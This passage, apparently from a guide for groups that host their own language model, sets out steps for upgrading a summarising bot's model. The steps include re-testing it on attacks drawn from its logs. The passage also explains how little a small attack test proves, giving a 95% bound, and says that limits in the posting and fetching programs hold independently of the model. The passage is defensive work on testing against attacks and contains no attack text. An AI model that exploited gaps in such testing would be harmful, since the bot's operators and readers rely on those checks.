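3. They repeat any compression and fine-tuning. An adapter trained for the old weights may not work properly with the new ones.
4. They test the new version on ordinary pages and on attacks, including any from the bot's own logs.
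5. They switch over, and keep the old files in case the summaries get worse.

Passing a small test proves little. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

which is about 3% for 100 attacks and 0.3% for 1,000. Even that applies only to attacks like those in the test.

A group that hosts its own model can switch to another at any time. If it has the necessary skills, it can also keep a tested version for as long as it likes, inspect the model's activations, and retrain the model on an attack that got through. The group needs to test each new model's resistance to attacks, but the limits in the posting and fetching programs still apply when the weights change because they don't depend on them.
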